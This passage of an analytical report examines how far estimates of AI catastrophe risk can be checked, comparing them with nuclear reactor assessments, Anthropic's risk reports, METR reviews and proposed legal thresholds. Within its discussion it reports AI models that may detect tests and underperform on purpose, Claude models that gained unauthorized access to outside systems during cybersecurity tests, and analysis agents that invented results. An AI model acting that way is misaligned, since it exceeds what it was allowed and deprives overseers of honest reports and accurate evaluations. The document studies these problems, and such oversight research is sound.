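Comparisons between AI studies are even less reliable, because the events differ. Carlsmith asked about a permanent loss of human power by 2070, which people might survive. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and Bates about catastrophe at any time after AGI. A person with consistent beliefs could give very different answers to the three questions. Differing definitions also caused disagreement among the ASSURANCE teams, even though they all assessed the same facility.

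The reviewers had an easier task than the plant teams in one respect, because Carlsmith had already chosen the scenario and divided it into steps. Most of them only had to supply numbers, as in the last phase of the Ispra exercise. There seems to be no published case of two teams separately building models of the same AI catastrophe. Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for each step and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Setting up separate models had divided the DIGMAP teams more than anything else. If the same is true of AI, the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers may leave out the largest source of disagreement.

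## Can an outsider check an AI catastrophe estimate?

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of millions, so anyone who wants to rely on one has good reason to check it. In rising order of difficulty, an outsider can redo the arithmetic, examine the inputs, build an independent model, or compare the estimate with events. Reactors and AI systems offer very different material for this:

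| Check | Reactor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | Minimal cut sets with their probabilities | Sometimes a chain of probabilities, often a single number or a rating in words |
| Examine the inputs | Component records, drawings, procedures, a plant to walk through | Test results and logs, mostly in the developer's hands |
| Build an independent model | Shared methods, and a regulator's own model of every US plant | No agreed method |
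| Compare with events | Three severe accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, and many precursors | No catastrophe, and a short record of incidents |

### Redoing the arithmetic

Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities and confirm that the product is about 5%, but a direct forecast, such as the superforecasters' 1% for the whole chain, has no calculation to repeat.

A developer's rating can be just as hard to recalculate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases its argument in the *Risk Report* (2026) on a series of claims stated in words. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training process, and tests of the finished models. Each argument on its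 own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining four fairly reassuring arguments into a very reassuring one is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each argument has a 30% chance of failing when an AI is severely misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If a tenth of each argument's failures come from a shared cause that makes all four fail, the beta-factor model gives 0.03 + 0.27⁴, or 3.5%, more than four times as high. An outsider can't redo the calculation without knowing how far the analysts thought the arguments depended on each other.

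Even a simple count can be wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that discusses whether AI could automate research, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of a staff survey.

### Examining the inputs

A reviewer of a PRA can trace a generator's failure probability to counts of failures and starts. Much of the equivalent evidence about an AI system is private, and the developer may itself be mistaken about it.

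Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so there were no alerts to review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly worrying misuse, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. It still raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". An outsider could not have discovered the gap by checking the reasoning in the February report.

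Test results are also hard to interpret because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges this may happen more often than its researchers believe, and that a model might deliberately underperform. The IAEA had a similar worry about reactor crews in simulators, but researchers could compare those crews with crews at real plants. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Such behavior could also undermine several of Anthropic's four arguments at once.

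### Building an independent model

AI has no counterpart to the NRC's models of US reactors, but METR has independently estimated one quantity that matters to risk, which is how fast Anthropic's models improve. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

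METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. So one team could get answers that differ by a factor of 2.6 from one set of data.

Using a different measure could have changed the result much more. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People's productivity at their own tasks isn't the same as the overall speed of progress, so 12 and 1.9 can both be right. But a risk model that used 12 would give a very different result from one that used 1.9.

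METR's estimate is hard for others to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The stated reason for them is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. Reactor operators also keep information confidential, but publishing a pump's failure rate wouldn't help anyone build a more dangerous reactor.

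### Comparing with events

An outsider would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show at 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 years. If the limit applied to each developer separately, ten similar developers could pool their records, but this would still take 3,000 years. A short record can't distinguish between very different estimates. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.0% likely if the annual probability were one in 1,000, and 99.9% likely if it were one in 10,000. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record with an old model may not apply to a new one.

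Smaller incidents are more common, and analysts could use them as the NRC uses precursors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same partner built all four tests, so these cases, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, probably don't count as independent events.

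The number of incidents found depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic found the fourth only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and noticed some that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the record before METR had analyzed anything.

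Turning four break-ins into a probability of catastrophe is much harder. The NRC has plant models for the equivalent step, but there is no agreed model of how a break-in could lead to a global catastrophe.

### A limit of one in 10,000 per year

Suppose that a law nevertheless limited the probability of catastrophe from a developer's systems to 10⁻⁴ per year. Independent teams assess one developer, and their estimates center on 10⁻³·⁵, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard deviation of 0.5 decades. A typical team would find that the developer exceeds the limit by a factor of about three. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the chance that a single team finds compliance is

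$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-4-(-3.5)}{0.5}\right)=\Phi(-1)\approx0.16,$$

with $\Phi$ as before. If the developer asks $k$ teams and submits only the lowest estimate, the chance rises to $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Estimate that counts | Chance of finding compliance |
|---|---|
| One team, chosen at random | 16% |
| Lowest of three | 40% |
| Lowest of five | 58% |
| Lowest of ten | 82% |
| Median of five | 3% |

A developer that can choose its assessor can therefore largely choose its result. It may not need to pay for all five assessments, because it could learn from the assessors' earlier work which of them tends to give low estimates. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since all five teams might believe their own numbers.

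A standard deviation of 0.5 decades is also optimistic. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates still had a standard deviation of about 0.65 decades after the teams adopted common assumptions. The middle six of Carlsmith's reviewers suggest 1.3 decades. With that much spread, a single team would find compliance 35% of the time, and the lowest of five teams' estimates would indicate compliance 88% of the time.

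If such a limit applied to all AI systems together, some of the reviewers' estimates would be above it and others below. Aschenbrenner's estimate, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, averages about 10⁻⁴ per year. Eight of the other reviewers gave higher estimates and three gave lower ones.

### Can such estimates support a legal limit?

These results show that estimates of AI catastrophe can't support a rule that lets a developer proceed if its estimated risk is below a numerical limit and requires it to stop if the estimate is above. Developers in the same situation should get the same verdict, but the verdict depends on who does the assessment. Developers and regulators can't use experience to settle which assessor is right.

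Disagreement between independent teams is a strong argument against basing a decision on one assessor's estimate, especially if the developer picks the assessor. It is a weaker argument against other uses of the estimates. When an analyst uses a single risk model to compare two precautions, some errors affect both in the same way and cancel out. The Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies, for example, disagreed much less about the ranking of sites than about mean frequencies. An analyst can also use a model to find which assumptions most affect the estimate. If a developer's low estimate depended almost entirely on one safeguard, a regulator could ask for evidence about that safeguard.

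A regulator could also require teams to report ranges. Suppose the developer complies only if a team's upper 95% bound is below the limit, and every team honestly reports a standard deviation of 0.5 decades. A single team would find compliance only 0.4% of the time, and the lowest of five only 2% of the time. But if every team claimed that its upper bound was just twice its best estimate, the lowest of five would pass 24% of the time. The rule thus rewards overconfidence, which was common in the plant exercises. It would also reject many developers whose true risk was acceptable, though some regulators would tolerate that.

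The regulator could also choose the assessor. That reduces the chance of compliance in the example from 58% to 16%, but the result still depends on which team the regulator chooses. Choosing five teams and using their median reduces the chance to 3%. Using the median doesn't help if all five teams overlook the same thing.

### The case for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for a more limited role for risk estimates. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. They recommend that developers set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

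The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly concern what society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. They also let developers measure different dangers in the same units, which helps them divide safety spending consistently. And a developer that sets its threshold in advance can't see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable after all.

They also acknowledge serious objections. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their systems, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Some harms may be too remote to hold the developer responsible for. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and even established industries have no common answer. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found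 that acceptable frequencies for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year.

Thresholds also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, possibly by making their own, or require developers to involve outside assessors. They also suggest dividing a danger into steps and giving each step to a different assessor.

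The numerical example shows when dividing the work among assessors would help. Suppose the estimate has five steps, and one assessor's optimism or pessimism shifts them all in the same direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 decades per step. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.5 decades. With a separate assessor for each step, the shifts partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to 0.1 × √5, or 0.22 decades. The chance of finding compliance drops from 16% to about 1%. But if the developer can pick the most optimistic of five assessors for each step, the chance rises to about 70%, higher than if it could choose only one assessor for the whole estimate.

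The law would also have to specify which scenarios a threshold covers. US rules for rocket launches used to limit each of three dangers to 30 × 10⁻⁶, but later set a single combined limit of 10⁻⁴. If an AI law set a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each scenario, a developer with a total risk of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ could pass by dividing it into four scenarios of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ each.

Using risk estimates only to set capability thresholds avoids mechanically passing or failing a model on its estimated risk, but the uncertainty in the estimates carries over to the thresholds. A team with a lower estimate will allow a more capable model before requiring safeguards. The estimate's influence may be harder to notice here than in a dispute over a probability, because the developer has already converted the estimate into a threshold score by the time it tests a model.

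Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to plans for outside verification, which is that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside auditors could be valuable but worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. On this view, more precise limits would achieve little until there are reliable measurements to compare with them.

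### What developers publish and who reviews it

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal review and a review by METR accompanied the report. Anthropic now issues broader risk reports every three to six months.

METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because its sample was small. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would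 have missed the weakness of the argument for it.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that assessment for METR, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Anthropic also had one of its models review the section before publication. According to Clubic, that review took 24 minutes and found the section broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but found one passage too reassuring. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't independent, because any undetected misalignment in the model could affect it.

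METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public version of the report had put the acceleration of research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and two hardly affects the risk, but a difference that small can determine whether a developer has crossed a threshold.

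Anthropic changed the terms of access in October, giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

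Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, and METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't simply giving developers the answers they want. But METR wrote most of these reviews, so they don't show whether another team with the same material would agree. The BEQUAR reviewers disagreed with one another even though they all had the same chemical risk analysis.

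### Numbers or reasoning in the law?

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers who sign it to specify what risks they will accept and to decide on that basis whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code sets no common numerical limit on those risks. Developers who sign must also give the EU's AI Office a report on their risk analysis before releasing a model, as the law firm BCLP explains.

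The code requires risk levels to be measurable, based on what the model can do, and fixed in advance, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. These levels are similar to the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Developers must also allow a safety margin for gaps in their tests, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This resembles a requirement to report ranges, and it gives developers the same temptation to understate their uncertainty.

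Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026 that goes further on verification than the laws in California and New York. Those states also require developers to publish safety plans, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. In Illinois, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

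From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for the developer's safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The choice of auditor matters less here than in the numerical example, because the auditor doesn't have to calculate a probability of catastrophe. Such an audit could discover that a filter had been off for eleven months, but it would be much less able to show that a developer's risk was "low" instead of "very low". The developer chooses the auditor, although McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law sets criteria for independence, including financial ones.

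Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes an exception for good-faith statements. The state could probably prove that a developer had misreported a test or an incident, but it would be much harder to prove that an estimate of one in 10,000 was false. A competent team could honestly reach that estimate even if most others would put the risk several times higher.

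## How could a benchmark exercise on AI catastrophe estimates be run?

Nobody seems to have run a benchmark exercise on estimates of AI catastrophe, or published a full proposal for one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, come closest. They report that 22 experts at a workshop were approaching a consensus that the field needs several risk models instead of one. They argue that disagreement between models is useful because it reveals which assumptions matter most. They also warn that results are hard to compare when groups use different kinds of model for the same scenario. But their recommendations don't include giving the same case to several teams.

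Organizers could borrow from the plant exercises and from many-analyst studies, in which many research teams answer the same question with the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds (a ratio of 0.89) to nearly triple (2.93), and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread. Recruiting only the best teams would therefore probably not have produced agreement.

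### One case, fixed in detail

A large cyberattack would be a good case, because risk models for AI-assisted attacks already exist and smaller attacks are common enough to count. The organizers would have to specify it closely, for example like this:

| Item | Invented specification |
|---|---|
| AI system | One version of a real open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with a stated set of tools |
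| Safeguards | A fictional company offers the model only as an online service, with specified filters and monitoring |
| Attackers | Criminal groups without state support |
| Harm | One attack causes more than $1 billion of damage |
| Role of the AI | The damage would have stayed below $1 billion without the model |
| Period | Twelve months from a stated date |
| Answer | Expected number of such attacks per year |

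The $1 billion threshold matches one that Jackson and colleagues cite from California's frontier AI law. The company is fictional so that every team can have all the information, which is also why the DIGMAP teams modeled a fictional reactor. The teams can run the real model behind the specified filters, and no developer has to release confidential data.

The definition of the AI's role could affect the results as much as anything the teams calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack a year causes this much damage, and that attackers use the model in 40% of these attacks but it makes the difference in only 2%. A team that counts every attack in which the model was used would get an answer 20 times as high as a team that follows the specification and counts only those in which it made the difference.

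In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the case left such points open, and two groups of experts disagreed significantly about what an AI's scores in hacking contests imply for real attacks. Some experts asked how good the defenses were and how much time and skill the attackers had, and the answers could have changed their estimates considerably.

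A loosely defined question also makes the spread of answers hard to interpret. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, 2022). The teams found effects ranging from large and negative to large and positive. Engzell objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for policies as different as pensions and housing (*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, 2023). Breznau and Rinke replied that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some suitable data (*Reply to Engzell*, 2023).

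Both positions are reasonable, but an AI exercise should define the event exactly. An exact definition still doesn't guarantee agreement. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI agents an exactly defined quantity to estimate from survey data, and valid analyses still differed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

### Three stages

In the first stage, each team would choose its own attack scenarios, model and inputs, and submit its estimate before seeing anyone else's. The organizers would then give every team the same attack scenario, described step by step, and ask for an estimate of its frequency. In the last stage, they would also supply the inputs, such as the number of attackers, how often each attacks and the average chance of completing each step. The Ispra exercise on human reliability restricted its teams in much the same way.

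The best evidence on how such a design works comes from an economics study, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), in which 146 teams estimated how a US immigration program affected full-time employment among people eligible for it. The teams first chose their own methods, then followed a common research design, and then applied that design to data the organizers had already cleaned. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 3.1 percentage points at first, rose to 4.0 with the common design, and fell to 2.4 with the cleaned data.

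The range widened in the second stage largely because some teams did not follow the prescribed design. Organizers of an AI exercise should therefore check that each team has analyzed the assigned scenario before comparing the results. They should also report more than one measure of spread, because a few extreme estimates kept the unweighted standard deviation of the economists' estimates at about 10 percentage points in all three stages.

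### How the stages divide the spread

Suppose six teams use three methods. The estimates below are invented and give the expected number of attacks per year:

| Team | Method | Free analysis | Common scenario | Common scenario and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00032 |
| 2 | A | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00032 |
| 3 | B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | B | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
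| 5 | C | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000032 |
| 6 | C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000032 |
| Highest divided by lowest | | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Standard deviation, in decades | | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The free estimates vary because the teams differ in their scenarios, models and inputs. With a common scenario, only the models and inputs differ, and with common inputs, only the models do. If the three sources are unrelated, their variances add up:

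$$\underbrace{1.26^2}_{1.6}=\underbrace{(1.6-0.8)}_{\text{scenario choice}}+\underbrace{(0.8-0.2)}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{0.2}_{\text{model}}.$$

The choice of scenarios accounts for 50% of the variance, the inputs for 37.5% and the model for 12.5%. A sponsor who wants closer agreement should therefore first get the teams to agree on which attacks to consider.

Four of the six teams gave the same answer in the free analysis, although their estimates for the common scenario differ by a factor of up to 100. Team 3 considered only this scenario, while Team 6 got 99% of its total from others.

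The organizers can also measure how much each team's estimate changes between stages, because the same teams complete every stage. In the invented example, the estimates fall by 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 decades between the first two stages. The variance of these changes is 0.8, which equals the drop in the variance of the estimates because the example's sources of disagreement are unrelated. If teams that list many scenarios also tend to choose pessimistic inputs, the drop will be larger than the variance of the changes, and the organizers will know that the simple division of variance among sources is unreliable.

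As with Carlsmith's premises, two models can give different results from the same inputs if only one treats the steps of an attack as independent. An attack with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds 3% of the time. If the AI instead has the same chance at every step, equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

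### What more teams buy

If the logarithms of the estimates are normally distributed, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ teams is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. That is 35% with 5 teams, 24% with 10, 19% with 15 and 10% with 50. Going from 5 teams to 10 therefore reduces the error much more than going from 10 to 15.

The organizers should assign several teams to each method, because otherwise they can't distinguish a difference between methods from a difference between teams. If they have 12 teams, they have to choose which kind of spread to measure more precisely:

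| Arrangement | Error in the spread within methods | Error in the spread between methods' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 methods, 4 teams each | 24% | 50% |
| 4 methods, 3 teams each | 25% | 41% |
| 6 methods, 2 teams each | 29% | 32% |

There may not be six methods that enough people know well, although six methods with two teams each look best in theory. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. One estimates each step of a scenario with the help of experts, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each variable depends on the others. Event trees and fault trees would make four methods. Teams should use a method they already know, since unfamiliarity with SLIM may have increased the spread at Ispra. However, teams that prefer the same method may also share other opinions, which would make the methods look more different than they are.

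Even with 12 teams, the organizers could divide the spread only roughly. If the true variances were those in the example, a standard statistical test would have about a 30% chance of detecting that the common scenario had reduced the variance. For an 80% chance, the organizers would need about 37 teams.

Recruitment will probably limit the number of teams. Huntington-Klein and Portner offered up to 200 participants $2,000 each, and about half of the 295 eligible researchers finished. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their risk models, and nine accepted. The work would also take a lot of labor. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks, and at that rate 12 teams would need more than six person-years.

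### Intervals, assumptions and quantities that can be checked

Each team should give a median and a 90% interval, so that the organizers can test whether the intervals allow for the disagreement between teams. If all the teams are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, a well-calibrated 90% interval should contain about 75% of the other teams' medians. If the intervals contain only 30%, they are too narrow. A figure above 75% would be less informative, because teams that share data make some of the same errors, which brings their medians closer together.

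The teams should also record their assumptions, but a checklist isn't enough. Breznau and colleagues recorded the choices each team made in designing its tests, but those choices explained very little of the variation in results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted AI agents' analytic choices into fixed categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. Teams should therefore submit their working models and a log in their own words, and give a reason whenever they change an estimate. The organizers can then find disputed assumptions that nobody had thought to put on the checklist.

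Nobody can observe the true frequency of billion-dollar attacks during the exercise, so the teams should also estimate quantities that can be measured soon afterward. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its inputs partly on such measurements, including trials that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI's help.

For example, the organizers could ask what fraction of novices with access to the AI model would complete a practice attack within a week. Suppose Team 1 says 40%, Team 4 says 5%, and 12 of 50 novices succeed in a later trial. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 14% to 37%, which is evidence against both estimates and gives each team a reason to revise its risk model. The trial wouldn't measure how often real attackers would try or how much damage they would do.

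Teams can agree on such intermediate quantities and still disagree on the final answer. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams used the same procedure. Even teams whose intermediate maps of brain activity were highly correlated reached different conclusions. If the organizers of the AI exercise collect intermediate results from every team, they can see where the teams begin to diverge.

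### Language models as extra teams

AI agents could do the same analysis for very little money. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, test six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The study it was modeled on, which used 164 human teams, took about 27 person-years.

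The agents disagreed for the same kinds of reasons as people, but over a narrower range of methods. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may have favored trend lines, however. The results also depended on the model. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet, 87% chose one family of measures of market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus chose another.

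Such shared habits limit how much information extra runs provide. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ runs is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent teams. With $\rho=0.5$, a hundred runs are worth about two teams. The spread would also look about 29% smaller than it would among independent teams, and adding more runs would not correct this.

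Using models from different companies helps, but probably not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Their errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. Estimating risk is a very different task, so nobody knows what $\rho$ would be for it, but choosing the best models may increase it.

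The agents' answers are also easy to steer. Bertran and colleagues ran about 5,000 analyses with four models, giving the agents different personas. Agents told to search aggressively for support for the hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. A third of all runs failed an audit by another AI. In pilot runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled a published finding instead of analyzing the data. An agent in an AI risk exercise might similarly repeat a well-known estimate such as Carlsmith's.

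Barrett and colleagues simulated five experts by giving personas to a single Claude model, which supplied estimates for their cyberattack models. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. The personas may help produce thousands of inputs quickly, but they shouldn't count as five independent experts. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate AI risk is circular, and that more capable models might give answers that serve their own goals. At the least, an exercise shouldn't use the model under assessment as an assessor.

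AI agents would be more useful before the exercise begins, when the organizers could give a draft of the case to a few hundred agents, look for points that they interpret differently, and clarify the wording. Agents could also rerun each human team's model with alternative assumptions. Gao and Xiao did something similar for ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. One agent listed alternative choices, another rejected the invalid ones, and a third calculated the results. If the organizers also want estimates from agents, they should report them separately from the human teams'.

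### Secrecy, speed and pressure to agree

A detailed model of a successful cyberattack could help someone carry one out. Even a list of success probabilities would show attackers where the AI helps most. The organizers could reduce this danger by choosing an attack whose techniques are already public and describing its steps in general terms. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favored publishing the broad findings and giving the details only to trusted bodies. Outsiders could then check less of the work, so a second group with access to the details should repeat the calculations.

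Using a fictional company avoids the need for confidential data, but the results don't describe a real developer. That is acceptable if the purpose is to measure how much the estimate depends on the team. Sponsors who want to know about a real developer could add a smaller exercise in which a few teams work with its private evidence. Developers may be reluctant to take part if disclosing a risk exposes them to lawsuits. Some workshop participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures.

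AI also changes faster than reactors do. ASSURANCE took about three years and DIGMAP four, while AI developers replace their models every few months. The organizers should set a short timetable, perhaps eight weeks for the free analysis and four for each later stage. They should also set a date after which teams can't use new information, so that teams that submit late don't have an advantage. If they use an open-weight model, they can keep an exact copy for later trials. The estimated frequency will soon be out of date, but the division of the spread should remain useful longer if analysts keep using similar methods.

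Teams might also move toward each other without learning anything. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the range of estimates shrank by 80% to 99% among agents that adopted the same kind of measure. But on one question, 87% of the agents using one measure switched to a second, and 68% of those using the second switched to the first, with no analytical reason for either change. Written reviews by other agents had left the spread almost unchanged. Huntington-Klein and Portner found that peer review had no effect on the economists' estimates, and most of the economists chose not to revise their work.

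People may be less inclined than AI agents to copy a highly rated report, but a sponsor who wants one number to publicize could still push them toward agreement. The organizers should publish every first-stage estimate, whatever the teams decide later. Teams can then discuss their differences, as SSHAC's procedure for earthquakes requires, and readers can still see how far apart the first estimates were.

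The most serious objection is that there is no true value to compare the estimates with. Ruling out even Team 1's free estimate of one attack every ten years, at 95% confidence, would take 30 years without an attack.

The organizers could partly address this by also asking about smaller attacks, such as those causing more than $10 million of damage. If one team expects 2 a year and another expects 20, a single year's count should show which is closer, provided investigators can tell whether the AI made the difference. That may be hard, since incident records often don't show what AI contributed, as Jackson and colleagues note. A team that predicts the small attacks well could still be wrong about how many would grow into billion-dollar ones.
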